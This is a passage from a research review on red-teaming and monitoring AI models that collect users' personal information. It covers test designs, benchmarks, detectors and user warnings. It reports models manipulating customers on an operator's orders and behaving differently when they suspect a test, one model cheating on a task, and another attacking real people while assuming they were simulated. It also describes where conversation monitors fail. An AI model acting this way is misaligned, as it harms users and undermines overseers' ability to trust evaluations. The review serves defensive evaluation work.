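A red-team test is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, so that its developers can fix the problem before someone exploits it. For elicitation, testers need to find out whether an assistant will collect personal information when an operator instructs it to or a planted message misleads it, and whether it asks for more than the task needs without being told to. Each question needs its own test, because a model could refuse an instruction to harvest data and still routinely ask for a full date of birth when an age would do.

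### Instructed elicitation and over-asking

To measure the effect of an instruction, evaluators need to know what the assistant does without it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as company chat assistants and advise customers on up to 540 everyday decisions between two options. They recorded which option each model normally recommended, then made the other one the operator's goal. The nine open-source models pushed the goal option in 54.1% of replies when the operator openly told them to and in 13.9% without any instruction, so the instruction accounts for about 40 percentage points.

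The researchers also paired each customer who revealed a difficulty with one who said the opposite. The operator's goal made assistants more likely to use a customer's finances as an argument for the goal option, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't. Comparing the two increases removes any effect the instruction has on customers in general.

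A test of elicitation could pair tasks where a piece of personal information is relevant with tasks where it isn't. Suppose an assistant without an instruction to collect data asks for the user's income in 90% of chats about tax and 5% of chats about recipes. With the instruction, the rates rise to 95% and 45%. The instruction adds 5 percentage points where income is relevant and 40 where it isn't, so it mostly adds needless questions.

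Results for one model may not apply to another. Fourteen of the 15 models pursued the operator's goal, but GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Telling the open-source models that the goal was approved company policy raised the rate at which they pursued it from 54.1% to 62.5%, which suggests that authority cues can influence an assistant as well as a user. These goals concerned customers' choices rather than their data, so the rates for elicitation could be quite different.

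Evaluators can test whether a planted message can mislead an assistant by putting a harmless request for a study code in one of two otherwise identical documents. They would then record whether the assistant repeats the request and whether it names the document as the source.

In a test for over-asking, the assistant gets ordinary tasks and no instruction to collect information. Before reading any transcripts, evaluators should list the information each task needs, because an assistant can usually give a plausible reason for a question it has already asked.

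### Varying the mechanisms separately

Measuring how users respond requires a different design. The published chatbot trials often changed several things at once, such as empathy and promises of confidentiality. In a factorial design, researchers vary each factor independently, pairing each version of one factor equally often with each version of the others.

Suppose participants ask a simulated assistant for a home contents insurance quote. The assistant requests five items that the quote requires and one target item that it doesn't. Testing two versions of each of five factors gives 32 combinations.

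| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the reason | The stated reason relates to the quote | The stated reason relates to something else |
| Authority cue | The insurer presents the assistant as a senior adviser | The insurer presents it as an automated tool |
| Order | The needed items come first | The target item comes first |
| Bundling | The target shares a message with two needed items | The target has a message to itself |
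| Rapport | Replies are warm | Replies are neutral and equally long |

Every combination should request the same six items once each. Otherwise a warm assistant might obtain more information because it makes more requests, a problem that made the trial by Zhan and colleagues hard to interpret. The easiest solution is to have ordinary software decide when each request appears while the model writes the rest of the conversation. This makes the chat somewhat stiff, but it separates the effect of asking from the effect of the technique.

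When evaluators test the assistant's own behaviour, they should not fix the number of requests it makes, because that number is the main result.

The bundling in this design is mild, since participants can leave an item out of their reply. An all-or-nothing permission needs a separate trial because it releases stored data directly, so participants cannot give a false answer.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | How to score it |
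|---|---|
| Needless requests | Requests per conversation for items that are not on the task's list |
| Targeted disclosure | Share of all participants who answer the request for the target item |
| Truth of the answer | Share of all participants whose answer matches a record made beforehand |
| Persistence after refusal | Further requests for an item after the user has declined to give it |
| The user's own estimate | New facts the user thinks they revealed, minus the number in the transcript |

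If researchers check the truth of answers only among people who answered, they compare groups that are no longer random, since a pushy assistant may get answers from reluctant people whom a polite one would have left alone. Measuring persistence after a refusal has a similar problem because different assistants provoke different people to refuse. Researchers can avoid this second problem by using a scripted user who declines the same item at the same point with every assistant.

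Deciding which requests are needless will probably be the hardest part of the scoring. Jiang and colleagues had two language models label every reply. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the models was 0.85 on whether a reply pushed the goal option but only 0.60 on whether it exploited what the customer had revealed. Two human annotators also agreed less on the second judgement (0.69, compared with 0.90). The models' agreed labels matched the humans' 96% of the time, but this was measured only on the 252 of 300 replies where the humans agreed with each other, so it is weak evidence about borderline cases.

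### How many participants a trial needs

Suppose 5% of people disclose the target item to one assistant and researchers want to detect a rise to 10% with another. The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two disclosure rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The required sample is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per arm.

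Most published trials had far smaller arms. The last column below shows how high the second rate would have to be, by the same formula, for each trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Trial | People per arm | Detectable rise from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, each phone message | 300 | To 11% |
| Zhan and colleagues, each set of instructions | About 125 | To 16% |
| Office-key experiment, with or without authority | About 59 | To 22% |
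| Zhan and colleagues, each chatbot | 40 to 45 | To 26% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Zhan and colleagues, who found large differences and counted how many items each person disclosed, which is more informative than a yes or no. The trial by Zhang and colleagues is weaker. If it had about six people per group, a yes-or-no comparison between two groups would need a split as extreme as 5 of 6 against 0 of 6 to be significant.

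A factorial design needs fewer participants than separate trials because everyone contributes to every comparison. With 860 people, 430 would see each version of each factor, whereas five separate trials would need 4,300 people in total. However, five tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive if none of the factors has an effect. Testing each factor at the 1% level instead would raise the number of people needed for the factorial design to nearly 1,300.

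Predictions about combinations of factors take more participants to test. Testing the prediction that a stated reason adds less when the item fits the task requires comparing two effects. Detecting a 5-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single 5-point effect, or roughly 3,400 participants, so it makes sense to test this prediction in tasks where the expected effects are larger.

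### Simulated users

Recruiting so many people is slow and expensive. A language model can simulate the user instead, but evidence from 2026 suggests that models are rather bad at imitating how people disclose information.

*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could predict 1,000 real people's answers to survey questions about sharing data with chatbots and agents. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers, which is better than guessing, and near misses on the four- and five-point scales counted as wrong. But telling the models about a person's privacy attitudes and experience with AI improved average accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, so they were mostly predicting what a typical person would say.

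The models were worst at imitating people with a lot of AI experience, matching about 37% of their answers, compared with about 42% for people with moderate experience. This is a problem for tests of trusted assistants, whose regular users are likely to be experienced. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models overestimate how freely such people share information, in which case a simulated trial would overstate disclosure. Their data also come from surveys, so they don't measure how well a model imitates someone during a conversation.

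In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether groups of simulated participants, rather than individuals, reproduced the results of 15 human studies, using 30 tests scored from 0 to 100. Twelve models each averaged between 50 and 64, and tests of behaviour had the lowest average, at 56.

A behaviour score of 50 means that the experimental change had no effect on the simulated participants. Above 50, the score rises with the size of the simulated effect, but the formula doesn't include the size of the real one. If 70% of simulated participants disclosed something on a casual page and 50% on a formal one, the score would be about 54, even if real people had behaved the same way. A score of 95 requires one rate to be 63 times the other. The scores above 95 reported for some behaviour tests may therefore mean that the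 simulation exaggerated the effect, not that it was accurate. The median score of 51.5 indicates almost no simulated effect.

In a test of whether people disclose more when a website links to its privacy policy, one group of simulated users gave false information at least 99% of the time, with or without the link. In another configuration, simulated users trusted a formal survey and distrusted a casual quiz, the reverse of what real participants did. Neither study found that larger models or more reasoning reliably helped, so newer models won't necessarily simulate people more accurately.

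Simulated users are still useful for testing the assistant's behavior, because they only have to present the same situation every time. They also avoid some harm, since it would be difficult to justify exposing people in real distress to an assistant told to exploit it. The customers in the study by Jiang and colleagues, who were anxious and short of money, were invented. Disclosure rates, however, should come from human participants.

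### Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour

Several benchmarks compare how manipulative models are, but few cover requests for personal information. *DarkBench* (2025) gave 14 models 660 prompts and used other models to check the replies for six "dark patterns", or designs that steer people against their own interests. The six are brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, anthropomorphism, harmful generation and sneaking, so a model could score well and still ask for far too much personal information. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) contains 401 expert-annotated examples with paired safe and unsafe replies, so it is better suited to testing whether a detector recognises manipulation than to measuring how often an assistant manipulates people.

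*CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation over several turns and criticises benchmarks that judge a single reply to a fixed prompt. This criticism is especially relevant to elicitation, because an assistant can build up to a question or persist after a refusal only over several turns. The criticism also applies to the study by Jiang and colleagues, which has some of the most recent results but scores one reply at a time.

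*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) probably offers the closest existing benchmark to a test of over-asking. Agents carry out tasks in mock phone apps that contain privacy traps. The researchers warn that an agent can complete most of its tasks and still violate privacy systematically.

A benchmark score also doesn't show how much information an assistant would get from people. In the experiments with 10,101 people described earlier, how often a model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it manipulated participants. An assistant that rarely uses such techniques might collect a lot of information because people don't become suspicious.

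### Deception and invented data

If participants know a study is about disclosure, they will probably guard their answers more than usual. Researchers can ask for consent to a study of a chatbot without saying which questions matter, as long as they explain the purpose immediately afterwards and let people withdraw their data. They should also tell participants which questions were unnecessary, or participants may leave thinking that such questions are normal.

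Tu and colleagues phoned people who had not agreed to take part, which made the calls realistic but harder to justify. Staged fraud can also affect people other than its targets, as the objection from the university's human resources department shows. Testing an assistant requires less of this kind of deception, since people can knowingly sign up to use one.

Researchers should also follow Tu and colleagues in not storing real answers. A chatbot trial could record only whether an answer matched. Invented profiles are safer still, but participants lose nothing by revealing an invented salary. As a compromise, researchers could give each participant a code that protects a small bonus, then pay everyone the full bonus at the end, whatever they disclosed. Participants would then have a reason to protect the code, though it would still be much less sensitive than a medical record.

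### When the model suspects a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 somewhat older models could tell test transcripts from real use when asked. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial model families. Because the models were asked directly, the results measure their ability to spot a test, not how often they think about it unprompted.

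A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. The model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks no real person will be harmed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in agent safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and a wrong description moved them in the opposite direction from a correct one.

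A small experiment on a newer model seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version. But the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the results may not conflict. peralice calls the work very tentative and tested only this line, the most "telling" of the changes from an earlier post.

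A clean result can be misleading if an assistant behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose an assistant asks a needless question in 10% of real conversations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time, evaluators would see needless questions in 0.4% of their conversations. This is a worst case, because considering the possibility of a test doesn't always change what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness of testing appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but that Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

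*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that when evaluators know a model's behaviour depends on the test setting, they should narrow their safety claims accordingly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

An assistant that presses a simulated user for a passport number should fail the test, whatever it believed about the user. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the situation was recreated, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important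 evidence even when a model believes that nobody real is involved.

Evaluators can estimate how much suspecting a test changes an assistant's behavior by telling it, in a randomly chosen half of conversations, that the test counts needless questions. If the rate of needless questions drops sharply in that half, a low rate from a model that guessed the test's purpose would be weak evidence that it rarely asks such questions outside tests.

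Realistic deployment settings can also make the test harder to recognise, and AISI has built a tool that simulates them. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues real conversations that have been stripped of identifying details. OpenAI has tried a version with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Outside testers can also use WildChat, although older conversations may not reflect how people use assistants now.

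Replaying conversations works well for testing over-asking, because evaluators can count the needless questions in each new reply. It works less well for testing persistence. The real user's next message responded to a different reply, so the replay has to stop after one turn or continue with a simulated user. Evaluators can avoid this problem by selecting conversations in which the user has just declined to share something and checking whether the new model asks again.

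## Monitoring dialogue and warning users

Red-team tests cover only the situations testers think of, and an assistant may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Developers and operators can also monitor real conversations for signs that an assistant is collecting information it doesn't need. If monitoring fails, the last defence is the user, who can decline to answer.

### Why single messages are not enough

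A monitor that reads one message at a time might see a request for a date of birth without knowing whether it came from a medication assistant or a recipe assistant. *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (Ai, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) presents SEConvo, a dataset whose labels depend on this kind of context. In its 1,400 conversations, generated by GPT-4 Turbo, a supposed academic collaborator, funder, journalist or recruiter contacts someone on LinkedIn. A conversation is labeled malicious if the requester wants sensitive information for an illegitimate purpose, and benign if the requests are reasonable or there are none, so the same question can appear in conversations with different labels.

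Other warning signs appear only across several messages. A monitor can detect that an assistant has asked again after a refusal only if it has a record of the refusal. Answers that are harmless on their own, such as a job title, a small town and an employer, may also identify one person when combined.

*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that a fraudster's first messages, and sometimes the first full exchange after them, were often too ambiguous to reveal the fraud. The study used 11,573 conversations extracted from 177,989 reports submitted to the scam tracker of the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. In these conversations, a fraudster made contact, kept the victim engaged and finally tried to obtain money, credentials or something else of value.

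### Following one conversation

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help disputing a parking fine. The table shows what a monitor might record.

| Turn | What happens | What the monitor records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The assistant asks when and where the user got the fine | Two items, both needed |
| 4 | It asks for the number plate | Needed for the letter, though the user could add it later |
| 6 | It asks who the user works for, and the user declines | An unneeded item and a refusal |
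| 9 | It asks which office the user drives to | Much the same item, after a refusal |
| 12 | It asks for the driving licence number | An unneeded item, more sensitive than the earlier ones |
| 13 | It sends the answers to an outside form service | A destination the task doesn't require |

The monitor first lists what the assistant requests and what the user discloses. It needs both lists because users can reveal things without being asked, for example by correcting an assumption. Ai and colleagues trained a small model to recognise messages that ask for sensitive information, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the model finds).

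Disclosures are harder to find with simple tools. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, a language model that extracted personal information had an agreement of 0.818 with a human coder, compared with 0.32 for Microsoft Presidio, a free tool that finds personal data using patterns and name recognition. This is probably because people disclose their health, jobs and hobbies in ordinary sentences, which lack the fixed format of a phone number.

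An earlier system had similar trouble. Tsinganos and Mavridis (2021), in *Building and Evaluating an Annotated Corpus for Automated Recognition*, collected 56 social engineering dialogues from hacking forums, books, chat logs and phone conversations, and labelled terms related to personal, technical or company information. Two annotators agreed on about 96% of the terms, but a model trained on the labels found only 51% of the personal terms, 64% of the technical ones and 56% of the company ones. These scores need some caution because the published F1 for personal terms (0.67) is higher than both the precision (0.63) and the recall (0.51), which is mathematically impossible.

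The next step is to judge whether the task needs each item. The operator of a single-purpose assistant can list the necessary items in advance, but no list can cover every task for a general-purpose assistant, so a model has to judge during the conversation. Even people disagree about this sort of judgement. When three annotators decided whether conversations in SEConvo were malicious, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.63. It was 0.89 for conversations that all three considered clear-cut, but these made up less than half of the sample.

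The monitor then looks for repeated requests. In *Applying BERT for Early-Stage Recognition of Persistence in Chat-Based Social Engineering Attacks*, Tsinganos, Fouliras and Mavridis (2022) report that 83% of the attackers in their corpus kept pressing their arguments to get the information they wanted. They trained a model on 16,900 sentence pairs to recognise when two sentences seek the same piece of information in different words. The model tended to match unrelated sentences that shared many words and to miss real matches that shared few.

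The 83% figure has no baseline from honest conversations, where people also repeat questions the other person has overlooked. Asking again after a clear refusal is therefore a better warning sign than repetition alone.

Escalation is harder to measure. Sun and colleagues had models estimate, after each turn, how close a fraudster was to the final request. The score was the probability that a model would rank a turn near the end above an earlier one, so guessing would score 50%. A rule that only counted turns scored 77.6%. The best trained model scored 83.4%, and four general-purpose language models without special training scored 63.3% to 69.9%.

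Most of the signal in this test therefore came from the length of the conversation. A monitor for assistants couldn't use length without flagging everyone who has a long chat. All the conversations were also frauds, so the test measures whether a model can tell how far a fraud has progressed, but not whether it can tell a fraud from an honest conversation. Victims wrote the reports afterwards and language models turned them into dialogues, which may have removed subtler signs of escalation.

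Finally, the monitor checks where the information goes. The text of the chat rarely shows this, so the monitor needs records of the tools the assistant used, the links it offered and what it saved to memory. Ordinary software can compare each destination with an approved list. Trackers on the chatbot's website need a separate check, because they can collect prompts even if the assistant does nothing.

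Who runs the monitor also matters. An operator can use one to catch requests that came from a planted message, but an operator that told its assistant to harvest data is unlikely to report itself. The company that supplies the model is better placed to catch such an operator if it can see the operator's instructions. Software on the user's device doesn't depend on either company's honesty, but it can't read those instructions or track the data once it leaves the device.

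### How well detectors perform

Ai and colleagues' detector, ConvoSentinel, works in similar stages. It flags messages that request sensitive information, judges each one alongside the preceding messages and similar labelled examples, and then uses the results to classify the whole conversation.

In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested ConvoSentinel and their own detector, SE-OmniGuard, on new simulated chats. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) compares several existing moderation models on scam conversations. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 571 cases from recordings of real phone calls in which callers impersonated prosecutors. The Korean police had released the recordings.

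| Detector | Tested by | Test material | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoSentinel | Ai and colleagues | 360 simulated chats | F1 0.80 |
| ConvoSentinel | Kumarage and colleagues | New simulated chats | Accuracy 0.68 |
| SE-OmniGuard | Kumarage and colleagues | The same new chats | Accuracy 0.81 |
| MD-Judge | *AI-in-the-Loop* | A set of scam and ordinary conversations | F1 0.90 |
| Best small model | Kim and colleagues | Scam calls and legitimate police calls | Accuracy 0.98 |

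The rows use different data, so they shouldn't be ranked against each other. ConvoSentinel's drop to 0.68 suggests that a detector can do much worse on conversations from another source, but the two tests also used different measures and slightly different versions of the detector.

ConvoSentinel scored 0.80, barely better than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.78 with two examples, and with only 360 conversations the gap could easily be due to chance. Its clearer advantage was that it used 61.5% less input text. It also scored 0.74 after only five messages, so a monitor may be able to raise an alert before a conversation ends.

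SE-OmniGuard's improvement depends partly on a description of the target's personality, which a real monitor wouldn't have. Kumarage and colleagues included it on the theory that agreeable people and conscientious people are vulnerable to different approaches. An operator would have to profile its users to get the same information, which would conflict with the goal of protecting their privacy.

The detectors that Kumarage and colleagues tested performed best on failed attacks, because those attackers tended to keep asking openly. The detectors performed poorly when the attacker built trust without yet asking for anything sensitive. Gressel and colleagues found the same weakness in commercial moderation tools, which flagged none of the study's simulated romance scams.

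The 0.98 in the last row may partly reflect the model learning to recognise one scenario, because all the legitimate calls involved a police officer issuing a summons. The general-purpose models did much worse, mostly because of false alarms. Kim and colleagues report false alarms as a share of all test cases, but half of the cases seem to have been legitimate, so the rate among legitimate calls is about twice as high. By this calculation, it was about 2% for the best small model, 20% for GPT-4o, 58% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 66% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models would probably do better.

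False alarms are still a problem in more recent work. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports that Gemini classified 351 harmless messages, apparently about a quarter of those in the test, as scams, even though its overall accuracy was 0.87.

A more basic limitation is that the requester in these conversations is typically a stranger using a false identity, whereas a trusted assistant does useful work between requests and does not need to fake an identity. A detector trained to recognise a stranger's approach could therefore miss an assistant that asks for more information than it needs.

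Harris and colleagues released recordings and transcripts of calls in which real people decided whether to disclose real information, which avoids one weakness of simulated data. Researchers know which students disclosed the requested information, so they could check whether a detector would have raised the alarm in time. But every call was a scam, and the callers used only 27 scripts. A detector could learn to recognise those scripts, so testing it would require legitimate calls from the same kinds of offices and some scam scripts excluded from its training data.

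### A hundred conversations in a million

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations and improperly collects information in 100 of them. A monitor detects 90% of the bad conversations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one in 112 alerts is true, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of all conversations correctly. This problem does not show up in the tests above because bad conversations usually make up about half of the test material.

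Catching more of the bad conversations would hardly help, since catching all of them would add only ten true alerts. Reducing false alarms matters much more. For half of the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 ordinary conversations. Published tests are far too small to establish such a low rate. ConvoSentinel's test set contained 169 benign conversations, and even with no false alarms on those, the true rate could still be nearly 2%. Researchers would need to test about 33,000 ordinary conversations without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 0.009%.

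A second check can remove many of the false alerts. Suppose a slower, more capable model reviews every alert, confirming 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirming 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so 14% of the remaining alerts are true. If a person spends five minutes on each, the work takes about 48 hours, compared with 840 hours without the second model. However, nine more bad conversations go undetected.

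This calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. Both might flag the same legitimate tasks, such as filling in a tax return, and the second model would then remove fewer false alerts.

A platform can avoid this problem by counting alerts for each assistant, because an operator's instructions usually affect all of an assistant's conversations. Suppose a platform hosts many assistants with 1,000 conversations each. At the same error rates, an ordinary assistant would produce about ten alerts, while one that improperly collected data in every conversation would produce about 900. The platform could identify the second assistant without being sure about any single conversation. It should compare assistants that do similar work, because a tax assistant legitimately asks for more information than a recipe assistant does.

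Planted messages are harder to detect, since they may affect only a handful of an assistant's conversations. Grouping alerts by the web page or document the assistant had read could help if several users encountered the same one.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

A monitor that protects users' privacy has to read their conversations, which most of the ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues considered sensitive. In the example above, human reviewers would read about 500 conversations in which nothing improper had happened. These conversations would be unusually private, because the monitor selects ones that contain requests for personal information. Stored alerts would also be an attractive target for thieves.

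Several measures could reduce this loss of privacy. The first check could read only the assistant's messages, which contain most of the requests, but it would miss the user's refusals and anything the user volunteered. Another option is to remove personal details before the text reaches the monitor. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes a customisable system of this kind for detecting phone scams. For monitoring an assistant, replacing a date of birth with the words "date of birth" would lose little, because the monitor needs only the type of information the user gave.

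A monitor could also run on the user's device. In 2024, Google previewed an optional Android feature that would use a small AI model to screen phone calls for signs of a scam. Kim and colleagues likewise chose small models so that organisations could run them on closed networks. If all the results stay on the device, however, a platform can't group alerts by assistant. *AI-in-the-Loop* uses federated learning, in which devices help train a shared model without sending their conversations to a central server. Sending only counts of alerts would be a simpler compromise.

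### What training achieves

Training can reduce compliance. In the office-key experiment, it cut the rate from 62.5% to 37.0%. It is much less clear how long the effect lasts.

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, tested this at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They gave some research departments a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder. One or two weeks later, four students phoned 48 employees, said their computers were sending out spam, and asked them to download and run a program to fix the problem.

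| Group | Ran the program |
|---|---|
| No training | 12 of 26 (46.15%) |
| Training one week earlier | 1 of 11 (9.1%) |
| Training two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (54.5%) |

Bullée and colleagues conclude that the training worked but wore off within two weeks. The sample is so small that this result is only suggestive. They found significant differences between the one-week group and each of the other two (p = 0.031 and p = 0.022), but exact tests, which suit small groups better, give p-values of about 0.06 for both comparisons.

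The comparison also wasn't fully random, because the researchers moved anyone who couldn't remember the training into the untrained group. They had intended to train two-thirds of the employees, but fewer than half ended up in the trained groups. People who remember a leaflet may be more careful in general, which would exaggerate its benefit. That bias doesn't explain the difference between the one-week and two-week groups, since both remembered the leaflet.

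The CREST article gives different figures for the phone attack, 40% without training and 17% with it. The 40% is also the rate for all 48 employees in the paper. CREST recommends regular training with new material and warns that repeating the same message may be counterproductive.

A much larger trial, published in 2025, also found little benefit. Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Those assigned to receive training after clicking on a link had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who received none. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, so the small benefit may be due more to how training reaches people than to limits on what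 they could learn.

The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on an email about a supposed change to the vacation policy. As in the pretext experiments, a story that suited the target had a large effect.

*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at a large Norwegian hospital. Shortly before a simulated phishing email, some staff answered a questionnaire containing a message meant to make them notice conflicts between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. Among them, 14 of 32 (44%) clicked the link, compared with 22 of 34 (65%) who answered a version without the message and 396 of 753 (53%) who answered no questionnaire. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The results are compatible with the message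 reducing clicks by as much as 45 percentage points or slightly increasing them.

The hospital's email filter initially blocked the simulated email, and the researchers had to arrange for it to get through. This is some evidence for stopping a bad request before it reaches the user.

### Warnings during the call

A well-timed warning doesn't depend on what people remember from last month. In the Irvine experiment, students knew a scam call was coming but not when, and 31% still complied.

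*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated scam calls to 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people. Before the scam message, participants heard no warning, a short one, or a longer one that explained what the call was about. Only two people pressed 1 as the message asked, and both had heard the longer warning. One had a problem with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time.

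The title overstates the result, because nobody in the group without a warning complied either. If the participants were split evenly, each group had 24 people. At the 4.9% response rate in the Arizona experiment, only about one person in the unwarned group would have responded, so the study had almost no chance of showing that warnings reduce compliance. It does provide useful evidence about warning design. Both blind and sighted participants liked the longer warnings, and their main privacy concerns were a lack of control and transparency. Some screen readers failed to read out the caller's number when the phone company had labelled the call as a likely scam.

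Kim and colleagues tested warnings on 98 people who listened to a simulated call from a supposed prosecutor. One group received no warning, another was warned once, when the caller asked for financial information, and a third received predictions at every stage of what the caller would say. By the final stage, average suspicion was 4.43 without a warning, 5.63 with one warning and 5.73 with predictions. The difference between the last two scores is negligible, although the researchers conclude that the predictions worked better than a single warning. The experiment measured suspicion, so it can't show whether either kind of warning would stop people from handing over information.

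### Privacy warnings inside a chatbot

Chatbots can show a warning just before the user sends something private. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* tested this with computer science students, who used a simulated version of ChatGPT with and without a privacy panel. The panel intercepted their messages, highlighted details that might be sensitive, and offered ways to protect those details.

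*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) examines whether such a panel can also teach people about privacy. Students did realistic tasks, such as writing emails and searching documents, and learned only afterwards that the study was about privacy. The researchers looked at what students considered sensitive before and after the tasks, and which features of the panel helped or hindered them. Both studies focus on how people reason and use the panel, so neither reliably estimates how much it would reduce disclosure among ordinary users.

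A panel that highlights every sensitive detail would also give useless warnings. Someone who asks about a medicine has to name it, so a warning about health information doesn't help them. After enough of these warnings, users may start to dismiss them automatically, as they do with permission prompts. A general caution may not be enough either, since nearly everyone in the experiment by Wu and colleagues approved unneeded data despite one.

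A more useful warning would identify the item that the task doesn't need, such as the name of the user's employer in the letter about the parking fine. Identifying that item requires the same judgement as the monitor's second step, so the warning would sometimes be wrong. Researchers could test whether it helps by randomly assigning people to a specific warning, a general warning or no warning, then counting both the unneeded items they disclose and the needed ones they withhold.

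### When the requester's identity is real

The reminder on the Dutch card holders told staff to verify all requests. That advice suits phone calls better than chats with an assistant, which is usually what it claims to be. Verifying the assistant's identity may even make users trust its next question more, even though they still won't know who wants the answer or where it will go.

Asking the assistant why it needs a piece of information is only a partial substitute. An honest assistant may realise that it doesn't need the information, but one with a hidden instruction can invent a plausible reason. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, misleading reasons were among the more successful strategies.

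Users can test whether an assistant needs a piece of information without knowing who is behind the request. They can leave it out and see whether the assistant can still help, or give a less precise answer, such as an age instead of a date of birth. If a letter or form needs a licence number, they can add it themselves after the assistant has finished. These habits limit what users disclose, whether the question came from an operator, a planted message or poor design.

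Passwords and one-time codes call for a firmer rule, because an assistant almost never needs the user to type one into a chat. With a fixed rule, the user doesn't have to judge how convincing the request is. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a company policy kept one participant from giving a work password.

Verification is still useful when an assistant passes on a request from someone else, because the sender may be an impostor even though the assistant is genuine. If the assistant summarizes an email asking the user to call their bank at a given number, the user can look up the bank's number independently.
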